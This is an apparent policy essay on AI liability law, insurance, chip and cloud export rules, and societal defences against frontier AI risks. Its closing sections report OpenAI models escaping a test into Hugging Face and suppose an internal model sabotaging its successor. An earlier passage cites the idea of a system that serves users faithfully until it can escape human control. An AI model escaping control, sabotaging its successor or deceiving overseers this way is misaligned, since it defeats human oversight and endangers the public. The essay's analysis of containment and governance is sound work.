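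Character.AI shows that this can happen in ordinary cases too. In January 2026, it and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle five lawsuits over harm to teenagers. Nine months later, Character.AI announced its bankruptcy. Anyone who sued after that would have had to compete with its other creditors or find a richer defendant.

The richest developers have the same problem with larger disasters. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a disaster costing $1 trillion, and the other a 1% risk of a disaster costing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company has no financial reason to choose the safer way, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

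Ramakrishnan and Shavell both think negligence works better here, because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing after an accident. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and a catastrophe would cost $200 billion. The table uses those figures to calculate each safety programme's average cost to a developer under strict liability, including expected damages.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Average total cost if the developer can pay $200 billion | Average total cost if it has $5 billion |
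|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

A developer that could pay for all the harm it caused would choose the comprehensive programme, while one with $5 billion would choose the basic programme. Under a negligence rule, if courts treated the advanced programme as reasonable care, the smaller developer would adopt it, because spending $50 million and facing no liability is cheaper than the $60 million that the basic programme and its expected liability would cost together. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the smaller developer would stay with the basic one, because it would have to spend another $190 million to avoid an expected liability of $50 million.

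Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger programmes. On these figures, that is true of the advanced programme but not the comprehensive one, which would be worth buying only for a company with more than about $30 billion in assets. Under strict liability the threshold would be about $37.5 billion, so the choice of rule matters fairly little. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, also dispute the standard view that insolvency is less of a problem under negligence. They treat insolvency separately from victims' reluctance to sue, which could matter for AI if many people each lose a little.

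Liability can make a failing company more reckless. A developer that expects a court judgment to bankrupt it may rush out a risky new model, because success could save the company and another disaster would add little to its losses. Ramakrishnan compares this to gambling for resurrection.

### Compulsory insurance

Shavell's 1986 paper also explains why a company with few assets may choose not to buy liability insurance. If someone with $30,000 insured against a liability of $100,000, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. A government can instead make insurance a condition of doing business.

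In the $50 billion example, suppose the newcomer's model has a 0.2% chance of causing the harm. A fair premium would be $100 million, and the precaution that halves the risk would cut it by $50 million. The newcomer would then have the same reason to buy the precaution as a company that could pay for the harm itself.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has taken the precaution. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it but weakens the incentive to take care when they can't. An AI insurer would need access to safety tests, security arrangements and models still in training. It would also need to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and might add a large margin to the premium because that estimate is so uncertain.

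Shavell also warns that such requirements can keep out companies with few assets, even when it would be better to let them in. The newcomer's research budget is $30 million, so it could not pay a $100 million premium. Keeping it out is probably the correct result if the insurer has estimated the risk accurately, but if the estimate is too high, the requirement needlessly protects the established companies from a competitor.

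A law on compulsory insurance must also specify who has to buy it, so lawmakers again face the problem of choosing a trigger. A requirement that started at 10^26 operations would miss the newcomer. According to the description of a talk at Harvard College (2026), Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, would base the amount of insurance on a model's potentially dangerous abilities. This trigger could cover a cheap but dangerous model if somebody tested it before release.

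### The nuclear industry's pooled fund

American nuclear operators insure one another under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor it runs, whichever company had the accident. With about 95 reactors, these contributions could total about $16 billion. No accident has yet cost enough to trigger them.

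Ten AI developers that each promised up to $5 billion could cover the $50 billion accident in the same way. Victims would not have to depend on the assets of whichever member caused the harm, so it would matter much less if the lead passed from one member to another. Members would also have a reason to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the nuclear operators set up an institute that inspects all their plants. AI companies might need protection from antitrust law before they could share as much information as the nuclear operators do.

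The fund works partly because nobody can run a reactor without a licence, so the government knows every member. An AI developer can be unknown until it releases its model. Congress could let a fund pay the victims of any developer, including one that had never contributed. But that developer would be no more careful than before, since other companies would be paying.

The members of an AI fund would also have to be able to pay after a disaster. A disaster severe enough to require the fund might lead customers or governments to stop using similar models, which would hurt every member at once. Such a fund also covers a limited amount of damage. Under the Price-Anderson Act, operators owe nothing beyond the fund, and Congress decides what to do about any further damage. A $50 billion fund would cover a twentieth of a $1 trillion catastrophe.

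### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate, so he would make companies pay before one happens. When a smaller accident shows that a developer was risking such a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for the larger harm that could have resulted. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* contrasts a system that reveals its dangers by causing a smaller harm with one that might serve its users faithfully until it could escape human control and do far worse.

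Suppose a release had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $100 million, and a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident that revealed the larger risk. An award of $500 million after the smaller accident would make the developer's expected payment 20% of $500 million, or $100 million, which equals the expected loss. Many more companies could pay $500 million than $1 trillion, although the forty-person newcomer still couldn't.

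For this to work, three things would have to happen. Near misses would have to occur and come to light, which is far from certain with a model that a company uses only internally. Courts would have to estimate the risk of an unprecedented event, and two honest experts might differ by a factor of a hundred. American law would also have to change. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* notes that current law greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would rarely be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $2 million in damage, Weil's award would be 250 times that amount.

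Developers might also learn to prevent embarrassing small accidents without making their models any safer. In a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger. He wants the largest awards to be for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

### Developers abroad and models that others change

Liability is harder to use against a foreign developer. An American court can hear a case only if the company has enough connection to the place where the court sits. Selling to customers there would usually be enough, but posting model weights online for free might not be. If the claimant wins but the developer has no American assets, the claimant can collect only if a foreign court enforces the judgment.

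Open weights also make liability harder to prove. A company that runs its model on its own servers can keep records of who used it and for what. If criminals download a model and use it to attack a power company, the victim may never learn which model it was. Ramakrishnan points out that this rewards developers for choosing the riskier form of release. Under negligence, a jury could count that choice against the developer, but the victim would first have to trace the attack to the developer's model. Someone may also have retrained the model or removed its safeguards, and the original developer will then blame those changes.

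The EU's new Product Liability Directive deals with some of these difficulties for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. They may also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

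If the maker is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative in the EU. A distributor can also be liable if it fails to identify one of these companies within a month of being asked. Online marketplaces can also be liable in some circumstances. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control takes on the maker's liability. So a parent in Lyon whose child was injured by a Chinese-made AI toy would probably have someone in the EU to sue.

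The directive would do less about a leading open-weight model. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and lawyers could argue about whether that exemption covers a model Alibaba gives away to attract cloud customers. A European company that builds the model into a product and sells it is liable for defects in the model too. But if a user in Lyon downloads the weights directly from a foreign website, there may be no importer or distributor to hold liable.

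Only individuals can claim under the directive, mainly for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so a hacked power company would have to sue under national law. A developer can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could be very useful to the company that reaches the frontier first, although member states may restrict it.

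The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, would go further by allowing claims for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about a product and unreasonably dangerous defects. It would apply to AI systems of any size. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the claimant could sue the deployer (the person or company using the system) as if the deployer had built the model. A foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering a system there, according to a summary by the Senate Judiciary Committee.

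This would help people harmed by a cheap newcomer's model or a foreign developer's, as long as the deployer could pay. It would also lead hospitals and banks to check whether a developer had enough assets or insurance before they used its model. Their caution might do more than the threat of a lawsuit to make a small developer buy insurance, though it would also favour already rich companies. The bill is less clear about internal models. It covers developers that build AI for their own use, but a claim of careless design requires proof that a safer design was available when the system was sold or distributed.

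### Certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) thinks tort law is the wrong way to deal with customers who misuse a model. If a criminal commits fraud by telephone, the victims can't sue the phone company. Ball expects AI to be as basic to the economy as telephones or electricity and to have a much wider range of uses, so he doubts that courts could sensibly decide which misuses a developer should have foreseen.

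He also notes that only about half the money paid out in American tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. And liability may not fall on whoever caused the harm, because people tend to sue whoever has the most money. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone, the easiest target would be Anthropic, however little it had to do with the harm.

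Ball's alternative would work as follows:

1. A government commission licenses several private bodies to write safety and security standards.
2. A developer can choose one of these bodies, which certifies that it meets the standards and audits it every year.
3. While certified, the developer is protected from tort claims over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.
4. It loses that protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.
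5. If the commission finds that a private body was negligent, it can revoke that body's licence, and every developer the body certified loses its protection.

The last step is meant to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models, so people could still sue a company whose internal model escaped and defrauded them. Ball also suggests a weaker protection for large disasters, such as those causing more than $500 million in property damage. In those cases, a court would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise.

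The scheme needs no threshold because any developer could join, and the private bodies could revise their standards as models changed. But it relies on developers wanting protection from lawsuits. Anthropic might gladly accept an annual audit because it has many billions to lose. The forty-person newcomer, which has little to lose, and a foreign developer with no American assets would both gain little from protection. The companies that liability deters least would therefore have the least reason to join, unless their customers insisted on a certificate.

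Open-weight developers might value the protection more. Ball argues that any liability regime would amount to strict liability for them, because a claimant could always say that keeping the weights private would have been safer. He would let a private body write separate standards for open models. It would be difficult to decide what those standards should require when anyone can remove a model's safeguards.

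### Ramakrishnan's limited defence of tort law

Ramakrishnan agrees with Ball about regulating companies but has more faith in the courts. He thinks negligence law fits AI well because it is general enough to cover a stolen model, a careless release or an internal test that goes wrong, and it lets a court weigh a model's benefits as well as its dangers. Under strict liability, a developer might withhold a tool for finding software flaws because a few criminals would misuse it, even if it helped defenders much more.

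He would make negligence easier to prove by adding a malfunction rule. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, that fact alone would get the case to a jury, and the family would not need an expert to explain what the developer had done wrong. The rule would be especially useful against an unfamiliar developer, since few outside experts would know how its models worked.

Weil objects that a court cannot find a developer negligent if it took every known precaution, even when the model is still dangerous. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. He seems right about the law, at least for obvious dangers. He also found no AI developer that had defended itself by arguing that its model's behaviour was unpredictable.

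The disagreement used to be partly about how much was needed besides liability. In 2024 Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argued that tort law should play a supporting role until regulation arrived. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replied that tort law should come first because it directly addresses the risks that developers impose on others. The next month Ramakrishnan moved closer to that view, writing in the *Wall Street Journal* that regulation might be premature because highly dangerous AI abilities had not yet appeared.

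He has since changed his mind because those abilities are now emerging. In his 2026 article, he concludes that society also needs rules that apply before any harm occurs. Besides insolvency, he worries that liability discourages developers from looking for dangers, because their findings could become evidence against them. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on a developer that had not hired independent evaluators, and make its directors personally liable after a catastrophe. Personal liability would give the directors of a judgment-proof company something to lose, even if their savings could pay for only a tiny part of the damage.

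### Liability and immunity bills in 2026

Congress had not settled any of this by December 2026. PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* lists the Durbin–Hawley bill as still in committee, so the bill faces the same January deadline as the FRONTIER Act. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were drafting a duty of care for AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws, so its effect on victims would depend on whether they could still sue under state tort law.

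Support for liability grew after the summer's hacking incidents. At the end of September, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A week later Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, published a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The same day, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

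Other proposals would reduce liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the models work and where they fail. The FRONTIER Act would limit lawsuits against the verifiers who check very large developers.

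The states have been cautious too. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general seek damages from developers that failed to take reasonable care, as Ball and Ramakrishnan describe. Its successor, SB 53, lost liability provisions before becoming law, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. A Rhode Island bill, S0358, is much stricter. It would make developers pay for injuries their models cause to non-users if a human who did what the model did would have been negligent or acting deliberately, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*. However, the bill applies only to "covered models", so a newcomer whose model fell outside that definition would still face only ordinary tort law.

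## Rules on chips, cloud computing and society's defences

To sue over harm from an AI model, a victim has to identify a developer over which a court has jurisdiction. Ecosystem-level rules don't require this, because they bind chip sellers, cloud companies, DNA manufacturers or hospitals. Some of these rules control supplies that every developer needs, mainly chips and rented computing power. Others try to make society harder to harm, whoever built the model.

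### What cloud companies know about their customers

A new company that wants to train a leading model usually rents chips from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, because building a data centre costs too much. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that cloud companies protect customers' models from theft, record who uses how much computing power, check what customers tell the government, and cut off customers who break the rules.

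Cloud companies already hold most of the information they would need. They bill by the chip and the hour, so they can estimate a customer's computation by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time rented and the share of top speed that such work usually reaches. Network traffic and chip activity also help show whether a customer is training a model or using one to answer questions. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Very few customers rent that many, so a cloud company would notice a customer that did, even if officials had never heard of that customer.

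The forty-person newcomer that trains with 4 × 10^24 operations would be harder to pick out. On the same estimate, it would need about 2,400 chips for 90 days, but a bank or a drug company might rent a cluster of that size too. The cloud company would know the newcomer's name and roughly how much computation it had used, which is more than anyone would learn under the American state laws on large developers. But it couldn't tell from billing records which customer had found a better way to train. It would have to look at a customer's code and data to learn what data the customer used or whether the customer tested for dangerous abilities. Security features on some chips may one day let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else, but these methods were still largely untried in 2024.

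A customer could also split its training among several cloud companies so that none of them saw the whole run. Heim and colleagues argue that this would be hard if the threshold were slightly above the size of current models. The next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation, so a developer would have to spread the work over more than ten large suppliers. This argument is convincing for a threshold of 10^26 operations, but weaker for one low enough to catch the newcomer, which could rent 800 chips from each of three suppliers.

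Customer records are least useful for overseeing the leading developers. Google trains in its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have had close financial ties with the cloud companies that supply them. The developers and their suppliers both gain from fast progress, so both have a reason to misreport. Heim and colleagues suggest inspections and protection for whistleblowers in these cases, and officials already know which companies to inspect.

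### The American draft of 2024

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a limited version of this idea. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any whose purchases could be used to train a large AI model useful for malicious hacking. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that this could include every model above a certain size, which Commerce left to be set later.

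Under the draft, officials would have learned if an unknown company from Hangzhou trained a large model in a Virginia data centre, but not if an unknown company from Ohio did the same there. Biden's order required American developers to report their own training runs, but cloud companies had no duty to confirm those reports. A foreign developer could also have rented from a foreign cloud company, which JD Supra noted the draft did not on its face cover.

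The identity checks were also too broad for this purpose, because they applied to all foreign customers, even those renting a server for a small website. Critics objected that the checks would invade privacy and hurt American cloud companies without stopping hackers. A rule limited to very large clusters would cost much less and could cover both American and foreign customers.

When President Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction behind the reports on training. The identity checks were based on a separate order from January 2021, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) cites.

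### The rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies

The US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to deny computing power to Chinese companies, and any information it produces is a by-product. Until then, the Commerce Department had not treated renting out computing power as an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore use chips in a third country that it would have been illegal to ship to China without a licence.

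Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together, and that an owner also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers later. Data centres that already served them have 90 days to get one.

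"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Heim and colleagues estimate that this many chips could train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 in about eight months. The rule will therefore slow a Chinese company that needs 50,000 chips much more than one that has an efficient training method and can wait.

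The rule doesn't name developers, so it covers a new Chinese start-up on the same terms as Alibaba. The supplier has to find out who its buyer's customers are and who ultimately owns them. That is difficult if a start-up rents through intermediaries, and the supplier needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the end use. Ownership was already a problem under the older rules. Quartz described a dispute in May 2026 over whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia without the licences they needed.

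Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned and monthly reports are filed (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Officials could learn from these licences that an unfamiliar company in Singapore was buying thousands of chips, but not what it was training. They would learn nothing from the rule about an American newcomer.

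### A different set of leaders to predict

Rules on chips and cloud services don't require predicting which developer will lead, but they rely on developers continuing to need suppliers that the United States can regulate. Today those suppliers are mainly Nvidia, which designs most of the chips; TSMC in Taiwan, which makes them; and a few large cloud companies.

This assumption is safer than a guess about which developer will lead, because a new chip factory takes years and many billions of dollars to build, while another developer can take the lead within months. The November rule also defines chips by what they can do, so it would still work if another American designer overtook Nvidia.

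Regulating AI through chips would work much less well if a Chinese company could make equally good chips in China. Heim and colleagues consider letting countries buy advanced chips only if they supervise their cloud companies, and acknowledge that this would work only while the United States and its partners led in chip hardware. Export controls also give Chinese developers a strong reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, so the controls may stop being useful sooner. They may still be worth having, since a delay of several years would matter a lot in this industry.

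American policy has changed too much to show how long the delay might be. In January 2026 the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse licences to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China and began to review applications case by case, Baker McKenzie reports. The rule published in the Federal Register capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the amount the company sold for use in the United States, and required buyers to screen remote users. Ten months later the department tightened the rules on remote access.

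More efficient training weakens these controls even if the Chinese chip industry makes no progress, because a method that needs a hundredth of the computation needs a hundredth of the chips. Once somebody can run a strong model on their own hardware, cloud companies cannot see what they do with it. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes this point about people seeking help with weapons of mass destruction.

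### Preparing for abilities to spread

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that controlling what developers build gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that such controls block good uses along with bad ones. They want governments to also work on reducing the harm an AI ability does, however widely it has spread. Their framework covers measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. If hackers targeted a power company, catching them beforehand would help avoid the attack, up-to-date software would defend against it, and a tested way to restart the grid by hand would remedy its effects.

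Toner, who co-wrote the summary of workshops on frontier regulation with Fist, makes a related argument that society should prepare for a dangerous AI ability before it becomes widely available. At first, only a few companies have the ability because the model is expensive, but costs then fall and other developers catch up. Keeping the ability from everyone forever would require increasingly intrusive control over computers and their owners. Toner calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer", which The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines as the period from the first demonstration of an ability until it is widely available. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner considers using this period to prepare more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the ability from spreading.

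An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI with nuclear weapons. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have taken an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. These efforts were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Chips are a similar bottleneck for training a large model, but not for copying a finished one.

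Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organisations change will determine how soon the effects arrive. If they are right, defenders will have more time than benchmark scores suggest. But attackers may adopt a new tool sooner than hospitals do, because criminals don't have to go through a procurement process.

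These measures suit an industry whose leader may change, because a hospital preparing for better hackers needs to know what the best models can do, but not who will build the next one. Defenders may have little time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. By September, about five months later, a downloadable model from Z.ai could build complete attacks at a comparable level, according to an American developer's findings in a report by the House's committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026).

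### Evidence on particular defences

There is some evidence that a government list of urgent software flaws can speed up patching. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are already using, and federal civilian agencies must fix them by a deadline. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024), by the security company Bitsight, found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws on the list and 621 days to fix others. The list may explain only part of the difference, since these flaws are often well known anyway. Even 174 days is slightly longer than the five months that separated Mythos Preview from a downloadable rival.

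Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, but this screening has a mixed record. In 2023 Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used simple disguises to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers sent them. Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, used AI to redesign toxins and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After its developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. Screening can therefore work well, but a government would have to require it of every supplier, because an attacker needs only one that doesn't screen.

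Shared incident reports should help everyone learn from one company's accident, whichever company is leading, but there is little direct evidence that they make AI safer. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins within days of each other in July 2026, so one disclosure may have encouraged the other. A reporting system would help with an unexpected leader only if it accepted reports from victims and cloud companies as well as from developers above a threshold.

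Support for critical infrastructure could include money, staff and AI tools for organisations such as small water companies. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) recommends models that learn normal activity and respond to anything unusual. The International Center for Law & Economics likewise expects AI security to resemble fraud prevention more than arms control. Both arguments are plausible, but neither source reports a measured reduction in harm.

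Many organisations that never built a dangerous model have to pay for these defences. Thousands of hospitals, for example, might have to replace old equipment because a few developers had made hacking easier. Much of this work is worth doing anyway, because human hackers exploit the same flaws. It would be reasonable to ask taxpayers or the developers to pay for the rest.

### When the leading model is a downloaded file

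The 20 November 2026 report by the two House committees' Republican chairs shows how rules on developers become less effective. It examines three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one assistant handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor the delivery company DoorDash had paid or contracted with a Chinese developer. The third company, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi to build its Composer 2 model, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Airbnb told the outlet that its AI activity ran overwhelmingly on American models.

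The chairs compare this to American phone networks buying cheap Huawei equipment that Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They argue that models are even harder to trace, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen by March 2026. The comparison fits data security less well, since Airbnb can run a downloaded model without sending anything to Alibaba. But the model may still have weaknesses that ordinary tests don't find.

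If the best model in the world were one of these files, Alibaba could obey an order to withdraw it and Airbnb's copy would still work. The November chip rule might delay Alibaba's next model but would not restrict Airbnb, which is American. Z.ai is already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what companies may supply to it but doesn't stop Americans from downloading its models. According to CDO Magazine, private companies could still legally use Chinese models in mid-2026.

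The House report's 12 recommendations rely mostly on users instead. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several, including a "bill of materials" that would record which models a product contains and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Such rules can be enforced even when the developer is abroad, because the contractor or power company using the model is in the United States.

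Their trigger is too narrow, though. A ban on Chinese models would exclude a small, harmless model from Alibaba but allow a dangerous one from the forty-person company in Singapore. Congress could instead require anyone running a critical system to test every model used in it, including American ones, and disclose where each came from. That would cost more per system, but the rule would not need rewriting when a new country took the lead.

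The chairs also want an American initiative to build open-weight models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that Congress was already considering a bill in September to promote such models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Airbnb might then switch to an American model whose developer had legal duties before release. But an American developer can't recall a downloaded model either, and criminals can strip its safeguards in the same way. According to the House report, stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's model costs a few thousand dollars.

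Criminals will not comply with a rule that requires a bill of materials. In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. The table compares how each rule would affect a criminal like this attacker and a company like Airbnb.

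| Rule | American company running a foreign open-weight model | Criminal running a copy on private machines |
|---|---|---|
| Order to the developer | Can stop later versions, but not existing copies | Same |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Can delay later versions, but not existing copies | Same |
| Customer records at cloud companies | Show who the customer is and how much computation it uses, but usually not which model | Show nothing |
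| Bill of materials | Shows the model, if suppliers report it honestly | Shows nothing |
| Ban on Chinese models in sensitive work | Stops those uses | Has no effect |
| Patches, DNA screening and backups | Reduce harm | Reduce harm |

### When a developer loses control of its own model

Patches and backups are designed mainly to protect against people misusing models. They may help much less if a developer loses control of a model that is better at hacking than anything the defenders have. Toner's buffer also disappears in this case, because it begins when someone first demonstrates an ability, and a model could escape its developer that same day, or months before the public hears of the model.

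One reply is that an escaped model would still have to act in a world that people can make more secure. To keep running outside its developer's computers, it would need computing power, and probably money and accounts. Bernardi and colleagues list loss of control to AI decision-makers among the problems that adaptation could help with, and Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could shut down a system that spread like a computer worm. Identity checks might also stop a model from renting chips under a false name. The OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July got into Hugging Face, so better security there might have contained the accident even after OpenAI's precautions failed.

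Developers can also give defenders early access to their models. The partners that received Mythos 5, for example, could look for flaws with the same model an attacker would want. A government could require such access whenever a developer found a serious new hacking ability in a model, even one it didn't plan to sell. That would restore some of the buffer, but it would depend on the developer testing its internal models and reporting the results honestly.

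These replies are fairly convincing for a model that escapes onto the internet and is only somewhat more capable than the people defending against it, but much weaker for a model that stays on its developer's own computers. A leading developer's internal model may already have tens of thousands of chips, access to the company's code and a role in training its successor. It could sabotage that successor without renting a server, ordering DNA or breaking into a bank. Nobody outside the company would have a chance to stop this, so a government that wanted to prevent it would need rules for the developer itself.
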